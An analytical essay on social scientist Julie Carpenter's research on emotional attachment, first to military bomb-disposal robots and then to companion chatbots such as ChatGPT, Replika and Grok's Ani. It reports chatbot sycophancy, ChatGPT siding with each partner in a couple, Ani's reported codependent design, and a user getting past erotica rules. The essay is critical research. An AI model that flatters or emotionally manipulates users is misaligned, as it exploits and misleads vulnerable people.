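# Julie Carpenter on emotional attachment to AI companions and chatbots

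## Carpenter's background and her study of soldiers and their robots

Julie Carpenter is an American social scientist who studies how people relate to robots and artificial intelligence (AI). She became known for a 2013 study of military bomb-disposal teams and the robots they work with. Since then, journalists have asked her to comment when people seem to care about a machine more than its usefulness would explain. In recent years that machine has often been a chatbot, a program that holds conversations. People use companion chatbots, such as Replika, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people also use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, as companions.

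Carpenter's *CV/Résumé (highlights)* lists a bachelor's degree with a concentration in film, radio and television theory, two master's degrees in technical communication, and a doctorate in learning sciences from the University of Washington in 2013. Before the doctorate, she worked on experiments about how people praise and punish robot teammates and studied what people expect of a humanoid robot in the home. Since 2015 she has been an external research fellow, a position listed under volunteer research on her CV, with the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, which studies the human impact of new technologies.

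Carpenter has written two books. *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces: A War Story* grew out of her doctoral research and was new when ISPR introduced her in *Our evolving relationships with robots* (2016). *The Naked Android: Synthetic Socialness and the Human Gaze* followed in 2025. On her website, Carpenter says it is about how cultural stories and design cues shape the way people perceive agency, form attachments and judge trust in artificial systems. Her *Press coverage*, a dated list of her appearances, shows the move from robots to chatbots. The 2013 entries are nearly all about soldiers, while later ones include a Swiss newspaper article on Replika from November 2017 and a New York Times story from January 2025 about a woman in love with ChatGPT.

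### Attachment and anthropomorphism

Emotional attachment, in the strict sense, is a lasting bond in which a person seeks out a particular thing or being and is distressed to lose it. The idea comes mainly from the psychiatrist John Bowlby. In her doctoral thesis, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) adopts his claim that a threat sets off a drive to stay close to "supportive others". She therefore asks when, if ever, a robot becomes a supportive other.

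Carpenter treats time as part of the definition of attachment. She discusses an experiment in which people played with a toy dinosaur robot for ten minutes and later felt bad watching a video of someone torturing it. She argues that ten minutes is too short for a strong bond. Years later, she made the same point on a podcast, Cyborg Goddess' *Transcripts for Season 4 Episode 6*, saying that you can like someone at a first meeting but attachment needs a shared history. In her thesis she also treats any bond with a robot as one-way, because the robot cannot return affection.

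Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A humanlike face encourages this but isn't necessary. Movement that looks purposeful or a part that works like a limb can be enough. Carpenter cites a study in which just over two-thirds of participants had named their Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Anthropomorphism and attachment can each occur without the other. Someone may name a vacuum cleaner and throw it out without regret, or grieve for a lost wedding ring without believing it had feelings.

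### The robots

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the military work of finding and disarming bombs. In Iraq and Afghanistan the bombs were often homemade, and EOD teams sent robots ahead to inspect them, move them or take them apart.

These robots look like small tanks, with tracks, cameras and usually a single arm with a claw. One common model, the PackBot, is about the size of a backpack, and soldiers can throw it through a window. An operator drives the robot from a distance, using its video feed and a controller like those for games consoles. On the podcast, Carpenter stressed that the robots do not look human, speak or understand spoken commands.

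Carpenter's thesis describes the soldiers' robots as either fully remote-controlled or semi-autonomous, though the semi-autonomous ones did little on their own. One soldier gave the example of a robot that could fold its arm back into the travelling position on command. Another said that if a robot flipped over, he would not want it to right itself unless he told it to.

Nobody had designed these robots to be likeable, but they moved and did a dangerous job. A chatbot, which talks but has no body, is close to the reverse case. Carpenter told the Center for the Study of the Drone, in *The Professor of Robot Love*, that the robot "is embodied and moves" and does tasks like those of a person or an animal. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* describes operators cleaning sand out of their robots, in something like a caregiver's role. When a robot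 failed, the team leader usually had to put on a padded suit and walk up to the bomb.

### How she did the study

Carpenter interviewed 23 people, 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. They had served 13 years on average, and 15 of them were in the Army. She recruited them in 2011 through Facebook and LinkedIn, by email, and with fliers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee houses near bases. Volunteers had to have served in the US military, trained with field robots and worked with them over time. She paid each participant $35.

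Carpenter's sample consisted entirely of EOD personnel, although she had not set out to study them alone. Her first contacts came from that community and referred her to colleagues.

Carpenter conducted nine of the interviews in person and 14 over Skype, each lasting about an hour. Participants answered a short questionnaire on their background and then 12 prepared questions. She asked about their training, what she would see if she followed them through a day in the field with a robot, how they split tasks with it, and how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She also had them define "robot" before the interview and again at the end. She and a fellow doctoral student then coded the transcripts separately and compared results, and two serving EOD members checked her findings.

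None of the 12 questions covers naming a robot or whether feelings for one had ever swayed a decision. Those subjects came up in stories and follow-up questions, so the thesis offers patterns and quotations but no count of how many soldiers did or felt a given thing.

### What the soldiers told her

On the questionnaire, every participant defined a robot as a tool, device or machine, but many then told stories that did not quite fit this definition. Carpenter calls this the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma", in which operators know that the robot is equipment, depend on it and lose patience with it, yet still sometimes treat it as something more. She contrasts this with how they spoke of each other, as family and as people to trust with their lives, which is how they seldom spoke of robots.

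Names were the most visible sign of attachment. Brady, an Army sergeant (all the soldiers' names are pseudonyms), worked with a robot his team called Elly and would coax it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled at explosives. Wade called his Fido because he looked after it like a dog. Connor's team slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the junior man named it Danielle so that he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". After Danielle blew up, the team voted on names for its successors. The soldiers knew that most of this was joking. Jed, a Navy senior chief, thought younger teams did it more. Carpenter also links the habit to loneliness, boredom and how long an operator had spent with one machine.

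Others saw themselves in the robot. David called it "an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine, said you could tell who was driving by how the robot behaved. When Carpenter asked Jed to imagine the perfect robot, he wanted a "full human avatar" of himself. This differs from fondness for a companion, because an operator who loses such a machine loses some of his own reach. Carpenter cites an experiment suggesting that people extend themselves more readily into robots that do not look human. If so, these soldiers' feelings depended partly on the robot not seeming like somebody else.

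The soldiers were often simply irritated by their robots. Radio links dropped, batteries died, and robots spun in circles for no reason anyone could find. Aaron said that if his team felt anything towards their robot, it was "anger and frustration".

The soldiers' mixed feelings were clearest when a robot was lost. Jed described anger that his team was now a tool short, relief that the bomb had not hit a person, and some melancholy over a machine that had "given its life to save you". "Poor little fella," he added. Ben spoke of a sense of loss, though nowhere near what he would feel for a wounded friend. When a bomb wrecked another man's robot, a sign appeared at the base with the operator's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Brady doubted he would miss any particular robot, but complained that each had its quirks and he would have to "learn a whole new robot".

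Jed and Ben were perhaps attached to their robots in the strict sense, though mildly. Brady's reaction looks more like annoyance at losing a well-worn tool. Carpenter wrote that her material proved "less about discovering whether EOD personnel became attached to robots" than about their conflicting experiences of them. She also reports that a 2012 survey of 746 soldiers, by a researcher named Kolb, did not establish emotional attachment to robots either.

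The soldiers were clearer about their decisions. In Carpenter's summary, danger to the robot "was reported to not affect operator decision-making". Brady first answered "yes and no", but then said that losing a robot was far better than losing a person. Rashad called robots "expendable" and said this was the reason for using them.

Interviews cannot show whether the operators were right. Carpenter did not watch any missions, and an operator who hesitated for two seconds over a robot he liked might not have noticed, let alone remembered it a year later. The operators also told her that their work depended on shutting emotion away until the job was over, and people who take pride in that would probably deny being swayed even if they had been. The sample was small, and participants had recruited their colleagues. Carpenter acknowledges that her findings show "relationships, not empirical certainties".

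### The headlines of September 2013

The study reached the public through a university press release by Doree Armstrong, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, published on 17 September 2013. Armstrong reported the soldiers' denials fairly, and more than once. But the title reflected Carpenter's worry about the future, when robots might look like people or animals, and the text ended with a much less qualified statement from her: "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." That may be true, but her interviews do not support it, since her participants had told her the opposite.

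Press coverage dropped the distinction within about a day. On 18 September, PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented the claim in its title as her "conclusion". Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* (2013) raised the question of whether soldiers were "becoming too invested in their AI buddies". "AI" was a strange term for these machines, since people steered them by remote control.

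Armstrong had quoted Carpenter as saying that some soldiers would "say they had a funeral" for a robot. Business Insider put funerals in its headline, though its article acknowledged that the soldiers denied any effect on their decisions. Gizmodo's *Soldiers are developing relationships with their battlefield robots* presented funerals as a general practice among soldiers. The Atlantic ran "Funerals for fallen robots", and the Christian Science Monitor mentioned a 21-gun salute.

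The thesis describes no robot funeral. The nearest thing is the sign in Ben's story. University of Washington Magazine quotes a story of such a salute from an anonymous Reddit comment, whose writer said that soldiers he had worked with gave a lost robot two medals and a full burial. The story did not come from Carpenter's interviews.

Carpenter has since corrected the story. She said on Cyborg Goddess that EOD personnel whose service she could verify told her they would never bury a robot, because the equipment is too sensitive to leave behind. She stands by her smaller claims that teams jokingly included robots in their meetings, and that a manufacturer's employee told her broken robots sometimes arrived with letters asking for that same robot back. A former EOD soldier also wrote to her that losing a robot he had named after his wife hurt him in a way he had not expected. His letter is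 better evidence of attachment than most of what is in the thesis, though he is one man, and he wrote because he had already read her work.

Her memory of the study has also shifted a little. On the podcast she spoke of 22 interviewees and recalled that nearly all of them wavered when they defined a robot for the second time, saying that it was a machine but that you get attached to it. The thesis prints both sets of definitions, and the second differs little from the first. Leon's second definition is "A tool." A few men call the robot an extension of the operator, and one says he loves it as the greatest tool ever made for the job. The men did waver, but in the stories they told her between the two definitions.

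## How she explains attachment to chatbots

After studying soldiers, Carpenter asked on Cyborg Goddess: if people grow attached to little tank-like robots that are not social at all, what will happen once robots can speak? She was thinking of future military robots, but chatbots reached the public first. She said she had worked on chatbots and other web-based AI before Hanson Robotics' very humanlike machines drew her towards robots.

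Carpenter has explained attachment to chatbots piecemeal in interviews, podcasts and short essays, and has published an article on the subject in the journal AI & Society. On her website, she describes the article in one line as an account of how people grow attached to chatbots as they keep using them, with consequences for trust, dependency and governance. She doesn't give its title there or say whether it presents data or theory, or whether it divides attachment into stages. The article is probably recent, because her 2025 CV doesn't list it. The journal articles on that CV date from 2003 to 2009, and none is about people attached to chatbots.

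### From social cues to a routine

Attachment starts with cues that people know from dealing with each other. Carpenter said on Cyborg Goddess that when something speaks and gives a fitting answer, even a simple yes or no, the brain is "attuned to interacting with it in a human-like way". Users also bring expectations shaped by what she calls the "human gaze", the cultural filters, many of them from science fiction, through which people build and use AI. Marketing adds to these expectations by presenting chatbots as "magical" tools that can solve anything. Some people therefore expect wisdom or sympathy before they start a conversation.

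Next, the chatbot gives back what the user likes. Carpenter told Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at the New York Times, that the AI is "learning from you what you like" and "feeding it back to you" (*She Is in Love With ChatGPT*, Hill, 2025). "Learning" here covers two processes. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so even before a particular user arrives, the chatbots are sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They then adjust to each user mostly by using what that person has written in the settings and in the conversation so far.

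Carpenter finds it easy to understand why users come back to a chatbot. Many Americans struggle to find a therapist their insurance covers, and a chatbot is always available and takes their side. She points out that therapists have a reason for not always being available, since their clients need to learn to calm themselves.

In a summary of her November 2025 comments to Star magazine, Carpenter writes that familiar social cues, pattern-matching and engagement metrics (measures of how much people use a product) make it easy to respond to a chatbot as if the relationship were mutual. With repeated use, the design nudges people into "emotional routines that feel natural", although the system cannot reciprocate.

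This explains why people return to a chatbot better than it explains why they would grieve for one. Carpenter recognizes that a routine isn't yet an attachment. In her essay *Companion Species, Revisited*, she discusses writing assistants and the software that picks out old photos. Such tools become part of daily life without anyone loving them. They lack the shared history that she requires of any attachment. With an object, that history may include looking after it.

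### A new social category

Carpenter connects these routines to parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds with a figure who does not know about or return them. According to Fortune (2025), sociologists coined the term in 1956 for the illusion of a face-to-face relationship with a performer. The article also describes Taylor Swift's fans rejoicing at her engagement as if she were a close friend. Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025. Its definition now includes a connection that someone feels with an artificial intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025). Carpenter thinks that parasocial habits are old and that chatbots deepen them by design.

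The word "parasocial" fits chatbots only partly, because it captures the lack of anyone at the other end who cares but leaves out the conversation. Unlike Taylor Swift, a chatbot answers a fan's message at two in the morning, and its answer refers to what the fan has just written. *AI-RP* (2026), a theoretical framework for AI companionship, lists "parasocial critique" among its keywords and starts from the observable communication between people and chatbots.

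"Synthetic socialness", a term from the title of Carpenter's 2025 book *The Naked Android*, broadly refers to the social behaviour that machines imitate. According to the publisher, designers build human qualities such as understanding and desire into robots, and the people who live with the robots also project those qualities onto them. On the podcast, Carpenter attributed socialness almost entirely to projection. She had not found a definition of a social robot, so she settled on any robot that somebody projects socialness onto, because socialness "lives in the people interacting with it". This definition includes a bomb-disposal robot called Elly.

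This seems slightly at odds with her comments on chatbots, in which she attributes much of users' attachment to design. The two views are compatible if design makes projection easier. A ChatGPT user has to invent less of a personality than a soldier did for his robot, because much of it is built in.

Carpenter argues more broadly that AI is becoming a new social category, a kind of relationship partner that neither "friend" nor "tool" describes correctly. She uses the word "relationship" only for lack of a better term. On Cyborg Goddess, she started with the armed forces, which at the time of her study classed everything as either personnel or equipment and had no third category even for dogs. She thinks a third category is now emerging for robots, and that people are still working out how to behave towards it. As an example, she described an online argument over "clanker", a science-fiction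 insult for robots. Some people objected that the word turned AI into an outgroup, and others replied that a robot cannot take offence. Carpenter thought that using the word revealed something about the speaker.

Some evidence from chatbot users supports this. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that Replika and ChatGPT users formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Neither "friend" nor "tool" describes that well. It is less clear that the category is new. Marianne Brandon, a sex therapist whom Hill also interviewed, treats relationships with chatbots as real and compares them to what she feels for her cat and what some people feel for God. People have long loved things that could not love them back in the same way. Carpenter's claim is most convincing when it is about the words and rules for relationships with chatbots, which are not settled.

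Carpenter also says that people give chatbots too much authority. In *You, me and ChatGPT*, a July 2025 Dazed article on AI and dating, she gives the example of someone who wants to know whether they acted well. If a friend says yes, the person may still have doubts and ask their partner. If an AI gives the same answer, she says, people "attribute way more intelligence to that than they should".

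Some of the people in the article fit Carpenter's account better than others. Des, 25, trusts ChatGPT about love because she considers it "unbiased". Emma, 23, uses it because it agrees with her, while her friends are "so brutal" and tell her to cut the man off. She wants comfort more than an authority. Lauren and her boyfriend both consulted ChatGPT about their relationship. She looked through his phone and found it encouraging him to see her as a distraction, just as it had been offering to write her a breakup letter. It was not an impartial judge for either of them, and Lauren had noticed that its answers always put her in the right. A few people in a magazine article cannot show how many users overtrust chatbots in the way Carpenter describes. Trust is also different from attachment, since a driver can trust a satnav without being fond of it.

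### Ayrin and Leo

Carpenter commented for Hill on the case of a woman who calls herself Ayrin online. Ayrin had moved abroad from Texas for nursing school, while her husband, Joe, stayed in the United States. In the summer of 2024 she saw a video of a woman flirting with ChatGPT and signed up. She wrote in the settings that it should respond as her boyfriend and be "dominant, possessive and protective". The chatbot came up with the name Leo, which is her star sign.

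She was soon paying $20 a month for the app and spending more than 20 hours a week on it. One week her phone recorded 56 hours. She talked to Leo between exercises at the gym, during breaks at work and as she fell asleep. Leo quizzed her on anatomy, suggested what to eat and took part in sexual role play. When a colleague showed her pornography on a night shift, she turned to Leo for comfort. One afternoon she asked whether she should go to the gym or go home and have sex with Leo. She made her preference clear, and the answer matched it.

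That exchange is a small example of Carpenter's second step, but Ayrin did much of the work herself. She wrote the instructions and found prompts that got around OpenAI's rules against erotica. She had to repeat this work because ChatGPT could take in only about 30,000 words of a conversation, a limit known as its context window, which they reached in about a week. The next version of Leo kept the outline of the relationship but lost the details. For example, Leo had invented two other women because Ayrin had a fantasy about a partner who saw other women. After the first reset, one of them, Amanda, changed from blonde to brunette. Leo had also become chaste, and Ayrin had to coax it out of that.

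Whenever a version of Leo ended, she grieved, crying with friends as if after a breakup and staying off ChatGPT for a few days. In December 2024, although she was supposed to be saving money, she took out a $200-a-month plan, which made each version last only a couple of weeks longer. By January 2025 she was on version 20. She told a co-worker she would pay $1,000 a month for a Leo that never forgot.

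This is attachment in the strict sense, and a clearer case than almost anything the soldiers described. Ayrin had sought Leo out for six months, and losing Leo distressed her. She lost little of practical value in a reset, because she could still get quizzed on anatomy in any new conversation. She missed their shared past, most of which only she now remembered. By contrast, when Brady, the Army sergeant, complained that he would have to "learn a whole new robot", he was at least partly missing a tool he knew how to use.

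It is harder to say exactly what Ayrin was attached to. It seems to have been a character she had largely written rather than any one conversation, since she went through 19 endings and started again each time. Hill mentions that Ayrin had taken part in online fan fiction and found her chats with ChatGPT similar. Carpenter's account, in which the system learns and the user gets attached, makes Ayrin sound more passive than she was. Carpenter also warned people to be aware that a chatbot is "not your friend". Ayrin said she didn't believe Leo was real and called Leo "an algorithm", but she said her feelings were real, so she treated the relationship as real.

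Ayrin's marriage shows what Carpenter means by a relationship without a definition. Ayrin did not know whether sexual messages to a chatbot counted as cheating. Her husband, Joe, didn't think so and compared them to pornography or an erotic novel. Ayrin felt guilty anyway, mostly about giving emotional energy to Leo, the chatbot, instead of to Joe. Carpenter had written a book chapter in 2023 on much the same problem, with a robot as the third party.

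In January, Ayrin could not imagine the relationship ending. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT, according to a follow-up by Hill, which the website FlowingData quotes and summarises. She had developed feelings for a new friend, a man who also had an AI partner, and she told Joe that she wanted a divorce. After OpenAI updated its models, she also found the new responses too agreeable, because she wanted pushback when she was wrong.

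Carpenter had said it was easy to see how people "keep coming back", but she didn't predict that everyone would. Still, what happened later with Ayrin doesn't fit her explanation well. Carpenter argues that users stay because they get their own preferences back, yet more agreement was part of what spoiled the relationship for Ayrin. Perhaps Ayrin's real preference was for a partner who sometimes disagreed, and the updated ChatGPT didn't reflect that. But then the theory could explain both staying and leaving. Or perhaps the update hardly mattered and she simply fell in love with someone else. One woman's story can't settle this, but it does show that a user can go from 56-hour weeks and real grief to near-indifference in about eight months.

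### Soldiers' robots and chatbots compared

On Cyborg Goddess, Carpenter said that people often credit robots with intelligence or agency that the robots lack, and that the same happens with chatbots "all the time". She also said that soldiers naming their robots was different from people naming boats and cars. Nobody includes a car in a meeting, she said, but soldiers who jokingly included a robot were treating it, during the joke, as something with a will of its own.

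Carpenter asks what happens when the machines talk, implying that if people bond with a mute machine on tracks, they should bond more readily with one that converses. That seems reasonable for soldiers such as Brady, who coaxed Elly along like a companion. The argument is weaker for David, who called the robot an extension of his hands. A machine that talked back would seem more like somebody else and less like part of him, so speech might weaken his kind of bond.

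Carpenter did not make the remaining comparisons, though some use her findings. She noticed that a soldier's feelings depended on his role. The operator, who drove the robot and looked after it, had a different relationship with it than the man on a ladder with binoculars did. One operator said he spent more time with the robot than with his girlfriend, and Ayrin's hours with Leo fit that pattern. Carpenter also likened one soldier's loss of the robot he had named after his wife to the loss of a pet. Ayrin cried after a reset, and her grief was at least as strong.

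Speech makes chatbots very different from the robots, however. A sign at one base was written in the voice of a destroyed robot, but a person had chosen the words. ChatGPT produces its own, and they can surprise the user. When Ayrin wrote that Leo's imaginary girlfriends were hurting her, the chatbot suggested that they date exclusively, and she agreed. Chatbots can also be adapted to the user. Brady had to get used to each robot's quirks, while Ayrin could tell ChatGPT what kind of boyfriend to be. The robots also broke down often, whereas a chatbot is nearly always available. Carpenter discusses this availability, but she compares chatbots with therapists, not robots.

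The biggest thing missing from the chatbot case is danger. Some of the soldiers' affection was closer to gratitude for a machine that had taken a blast in place of a person, and Leo took no risks for Ayrin. But in one way a chatbot fits the "supportive others" of Carpenter's thesis better than the robots did, because a bomb-disposal robot could protect a frightened soldier but could not comfort him. After the incident on the night shift, Leo told Ayrin that her comfort and well-being were its top priorities, which is the kind of thing a supportive other says, whatever lay behind the words.

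The soldiers' robots also belonged to the military, which needed operators to be willing to lose them. Nobody made money when Brady called his robot "honey", but OpenAI was charging Ayrin $200 a month, and she was still paying after she had almost stopped talking to Leo.

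## What she says companies do with attachment, and what she asks of them

Payments like Ayrin's $200 a month give companies a reason to want attached customers. Much of Carpenter's recent commentary is about how companies act on that incentive.

She has mostly commented on one product at a time, but her remarks together form an argument. A chatbot company needs people to come back. They come back to something that seems to care about them, and perhaps even more readily to something that seems to need them, so the company profits from simulating both. Someone who feels cared for will also talk about things they would tell few other people, and the company keeps the conversation. If the advice turns out badly, the user has no person to blame, and the company can say it only supplied software.

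None of this requires bad intentions. If staff test several versions of a chatbot and keep whichever holds users longest, they may end up building a needy one without meaning to.

Carpenter often makes three complaints together: companies manipulate users, take their private information, and avoid accountability. A company could do any one of these without the others. For example, it could delete every conversation overnight but sell a chatbot that pleads with people to stay. Another company could sell an honest chatbot but keep everything users tell it. Either company could accept or refuse responsibility for any harm.

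### Grok's companions

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a set of animated companions. That November, the New York Post asked Carpenter about two flirtatious ones, Ani and Valentine. In her summary, Carpenter says that companies build such systems for "engagement and retention", not humanlike intimacy. She says the characters "mirror emotion and mimic human vulnerabilities" to keep people talking, and that comfort becomes very hard to distinguish from manipulation.

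Carpenter's point about vulnerability is her sharpest here, because a chatbot that seems lonely or jealous makes people feel obliged to return, while flattery only gives them a reason to. Ani's operating instructions support her point. Daily Citizen's *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot* quotes them as describing Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a "committed, codependent relationship", who expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". The characters also gain abilities the more someone uses them, and after repeated use Ani is to be "explicit and intimate most of the time". Daily Citizen isn't a neutral source, since it belongs to Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian group that campaigns against pornography, but the instructions are damning even without its commentary.

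Other critics see the same motive. In The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that presses tech companies to make safer products, describes a "race to intimacy" in which companies know that attachment brings them engagement and market share. Musk has said that the companions will strengthen people's real-world connections, and he predicted a higher birth rate. But a character who demands undivided adoration seems unlikely to encourage users to date other people.

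Carpenter thinks social cues work on people who know perfectly well that they are talking to a machine. This suggests a reply to anyone who objects that nobody mistakes a cartoon in fishnet stockings for a real girlfriend, and that video games also reward people for playing longer. But it doesn't establish when a cue becomes manipulation. Carpenter lists "At what point does simulated affection become detrimental emotional manipulation?" among the questions that drive her work, and she leaves it open.

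Her claim also fits Ani better than it fits general-purpose chatbots. xAI designed Ani to be devoted to users, whereas Ayrin herself instructed ChatGPT to play the devoted Leo. OpenAI charged Ayrin a flat monthly fee, so the week she spent 56 hours on ChatGPT cost the company more than a week of light use and brought in no extra revenue. A company that charges this way gains when users keep subscribing, but not necessarily when they use the product more, and Carpenter doesn't distinguish between the two. If the company sells advertising, more use can bring in more revenue, because each message is another chance to show an advert.

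### Sexual content and intimate data

In October 2025, Carpenter commented on OpenAI's decision to permit adult content in ChatGPT. She says on her website that her concern is the use of emotional expression to "normalize the sharing of intimate data with big AI businesses", not "the creative expression of sexuality". She calls chatbots a form of surveillance, because companies collect and reuse what people say in ways that users "rarely understand or control". She doesn't seem to oppose couples using AI in their sex lives. Her list of press coverage includes a June 2025 TMZ item in which an "expert", presumably Carpenter, encourages people to use AI to "spice up" a relationship.

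She returns to the worry about data in her other writing. In "Asimov Cocktail", a piece for a 2025 anthology, she imagines chatting to a robot at a party while it silently records her words, expressions and habits. In her essay "The Afterlife of a Prompt", she argues that a private remark typed into a chatbot loses its emotional context and becomes part of the statistical material companies use to build later systems.

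"Surveillance" here covers two different risks, one from training models on conversations and one from storing them. When a company trains a model on millions of conversations, any one person's confession usually has very little effect on the model. A stored transcript linked to that person's name is more dangerous, because a hacker could steal it, a court could demand it, or the company could use it to target adverts. Sexual conversations are riskier still, since they can expose someone to blackmail.

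Attachment makes the problem worse. By Carpenter's definition, it requires a shared history, and much of a user's history with a chatbot is also stored on a company's server. Someone who talks to a companion every night for six months reveals far more about their life than someone who asks a search engine about a rash, and may have to erase the companion's memory to take that information back.

### Chatbots as therapists

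In a note about her July 2025 interview with Dazed, Carpenter warns against using generative AI in place of a therapist. She writes that these systems cannot offer genuine care and may reinforce harmful or destructive behaviour. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, does not protect the conversations, and companies can use them to train future models, which she calls "commodifying personal pain".

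Her point about privacy is well supported. HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them, and a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot to the public is ordinarily none of these. What someone tells ChatGPT therefore lacks the HIPAA protection it would have if they told a therapist.

The point about genuine care is weaker, because a self-help book can help people without caring about them. Whether a chatbot will challenge a user who is making things worse matters more, and a sycophantic one is unlikely to. ChatGPT always took Lauren's side, but others in the Dazed article got more from it. Quadir Moore, a 23-year-old in New York who has BPD, said it helped him work out his needs, which made them easier to communicate. Berta, 30, said ChatGPT and a supportive group of friends had helped her leave a narcissistic relationship, though she was wary of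 feeling that she had to "check Chat first" about everything.

Carpenter grants that people turn to chatbots because of a "very real crisis" in access to mental healthcare in the United States, but she thinks that unregulated tools risk deepening the harm. In her essay "The Comfort of Scale" she also objects to the promotion of chatbots for "emotional detox". She argues that this idea treats distress as a load to hand over to a machine, when people's surroundings and the expectations on them produce it. She may well be right about the causes, but her argument is not much help to someone who can't afford a therapist this month.

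Carpenter told Dazed that AI companies "can't have it both ways". She said they cannot present a chatbot as having authority and wisdom that it lacks, and then not take responsibility for the misinformation it gives. A month earlier, she had made a related point to Axios about chief executives who send AI versions of themselves to meetings. If a message caused a backlash, she wrote, it was easy to imagine the executive saying, "That wasn't me, that was the AI."

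Companies are easier to hold accountable for misinformation, because someone can point to the false statement. Suppose instead that a chatbot agrees with a lonely man for six months and he stops seeing his friends. Every message may have been harmless, and it would be hard to show that the chatbot was to blame rather than his loneliness. Carpenter's demand for accountability covers this case too, but she doesn't explain how anyone would establish responsibility.

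### The Hyodol doll

Hyodol, a South Korean startup, makes a soft talking doll of the same name that runs on ChatGPT. It is meant for old people, many of whom live alone. The doll reminds them to eat and take their medicine, and it notifies relatives if its sensors detect an emergency. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025), it also monitors their mental state and sends reports to care workers. In June, The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reported that, according to the company, about 14,500 are in use in the country. Individuals own some of them, governments rent out others, and nursing homes use them too.

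Carpenter discussed the doll with the journalist Michelle Kim for an August 2025 article in Rest of World. In her own summary, Carpenter says the dolls are marketed as companions but "operate as monitors". Some owners call them grandchildren, which suggests to her that people readily use the language of family once machines take over care work.

She is gentler here than about Grok. She accepts that the data collection is meant to improve care, and she repeats Kim's point that the doll gives care workers a "first layer" of observation and does not replace them. The need is real. About 42 per cent of South Korean households consist of one person, and officials give old people devices, some of which detect signs of a lonely death. Bang, a woman in Yongin whose daughter lives far away and has health problems of her own, told The Star that having Hyodol by her side was "a huge help".

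The charge of manipulation doesn't fit this product very well, because a city that rents dolls wants fewer emergencies and cheaper care, and has no obvious reason to care how many hours a resident spends chatting. Privacy is more of a problem. A doll needs sensors to call for help, so a company can't solve the problem by collecting no data. Carpenter therefore asks about consent: how much control users "(or their caregivers)" have over the data, and how fully they understand the trade-off.

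There is a possible conflict in what she puts in brackets. An old woman might tell her "grandchild" that she has stopped taking a pill, without expecting her care worker to hear of it, but the care worker would want to know. The fonder she is of the doll, the easier it is to forget who else may be listening. In her essay "The Work of Being Read", Carpenter adds that people put too much faith in emotions inferred from data. If the doll records less conversation than usual one week, its owner may be depressed, or her sister may have been visiting.

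### AI versions of the dead

Grief AI imitates someone who has died, so companies don't have to create the user's attachment. A widow, for example, already loves her husband's voice. In *How AI is changing the face of grief*, Molloy (2026) distinguishes archives of a dead person's recordings from generative systems, which invent new things for that person to say. An advert for one generative app, 2wai, shows a grandson talking to his dead grandmother from his first words until he has a child.

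Carpenter's essay "Your Settings Are Saved" is about consent and what she calls "the right to remain dead". She asks who gets to shape a simulation of a dead person, and what happens when people treat it as that person's authoritative voice. One can imagine siblings disagreeing about whether to sell the family house after one of them has asked the chatbot what their mother would have wanted. More recently, Carpenter told the counsellor Charles Hill Jr that both the dead and the grieving need privacy, and discussed how continued contact with a simulation can shape grief. In her short description of the interview, she doesn't say whether the effect is good or bad.

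The dead have little legal protection, because privacy law generally stops applying when a person dies. On Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbots, someone made, without consent, a chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, a young woman who had been murdered. The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor told Molloy that many bereaved people imagine conversations with the person who died. Once they have those conversations with a chatbot, she said, a company owns that information and can use it to influence their attention and spending.

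*AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a man named Anthony who built a "memorial companion" on an ordinary companion platform instead of buying a specialized product. Many others do the same because ordinary platforms are cheaper and easier to use, so rules written only for grief companies would not cover them. Anthony's family disliked the idea at first but came to accept it more over time.

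### What she asks for

Carpenter was thinking about makers' duties well before ChatGPT. Her CV lists a 2016 talk on "our ethical responsibilities as makers" and a 2018 one on robots and dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices against their own interests. The central principle she asks designers to follow comes from an essay on what happens when systems break under pressure, in which she writes that protecting the most vulnerable "is how systems should be designed in the first place". She also wants people to ask whether they should expect comfort from machines, not only whether machines can provide it. She once helped build Q, a voice for digital assistants that sounds neither male nor female, as an alternative to a design she disliked, but it dealt with gender stereotypes rather than attachment.

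Carpenter wants companies to take responsibility in proportion to the authority they claim, and to adopt data practices that users can understand and control. She doesn't say how long a company may keep an intimate conversation, or whether a companion may tell users it is sad when they log off.

On 14 February 2025, Carpenter joined a panel called "AI in Love", held by Policy Horizons Canada, a government body that studies how the future might affect policy. The other speakers were Marisa Tschopp, an expert on the subject, and representatives of the Prime Minister's Youth Council. In Carpenter's account, the panel asked how lawmakers should regulate relationships with AI so that they are ethical and safe, and how to balance innovation with well-being, but she doesn't report any answers. She does call AI therapy tools "unregulated", clearly as a criticism.

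Carpenter gives her most specific advice to users. She says they should not use a chatbot in place of a therapist, and should know that health privacy law doesn't cover what they tell it. But even with users, she prefers raising problems to setting rules. She discussed why a bond with a chatbot can start to feel like cheating on a partner in *AI Relationships*, a September 2025 episode of the relationship podcast Multiamory. In her summary, she lists that question along with privacy and accountability, but gives couples no test for deciding whether such a bond is cheating.

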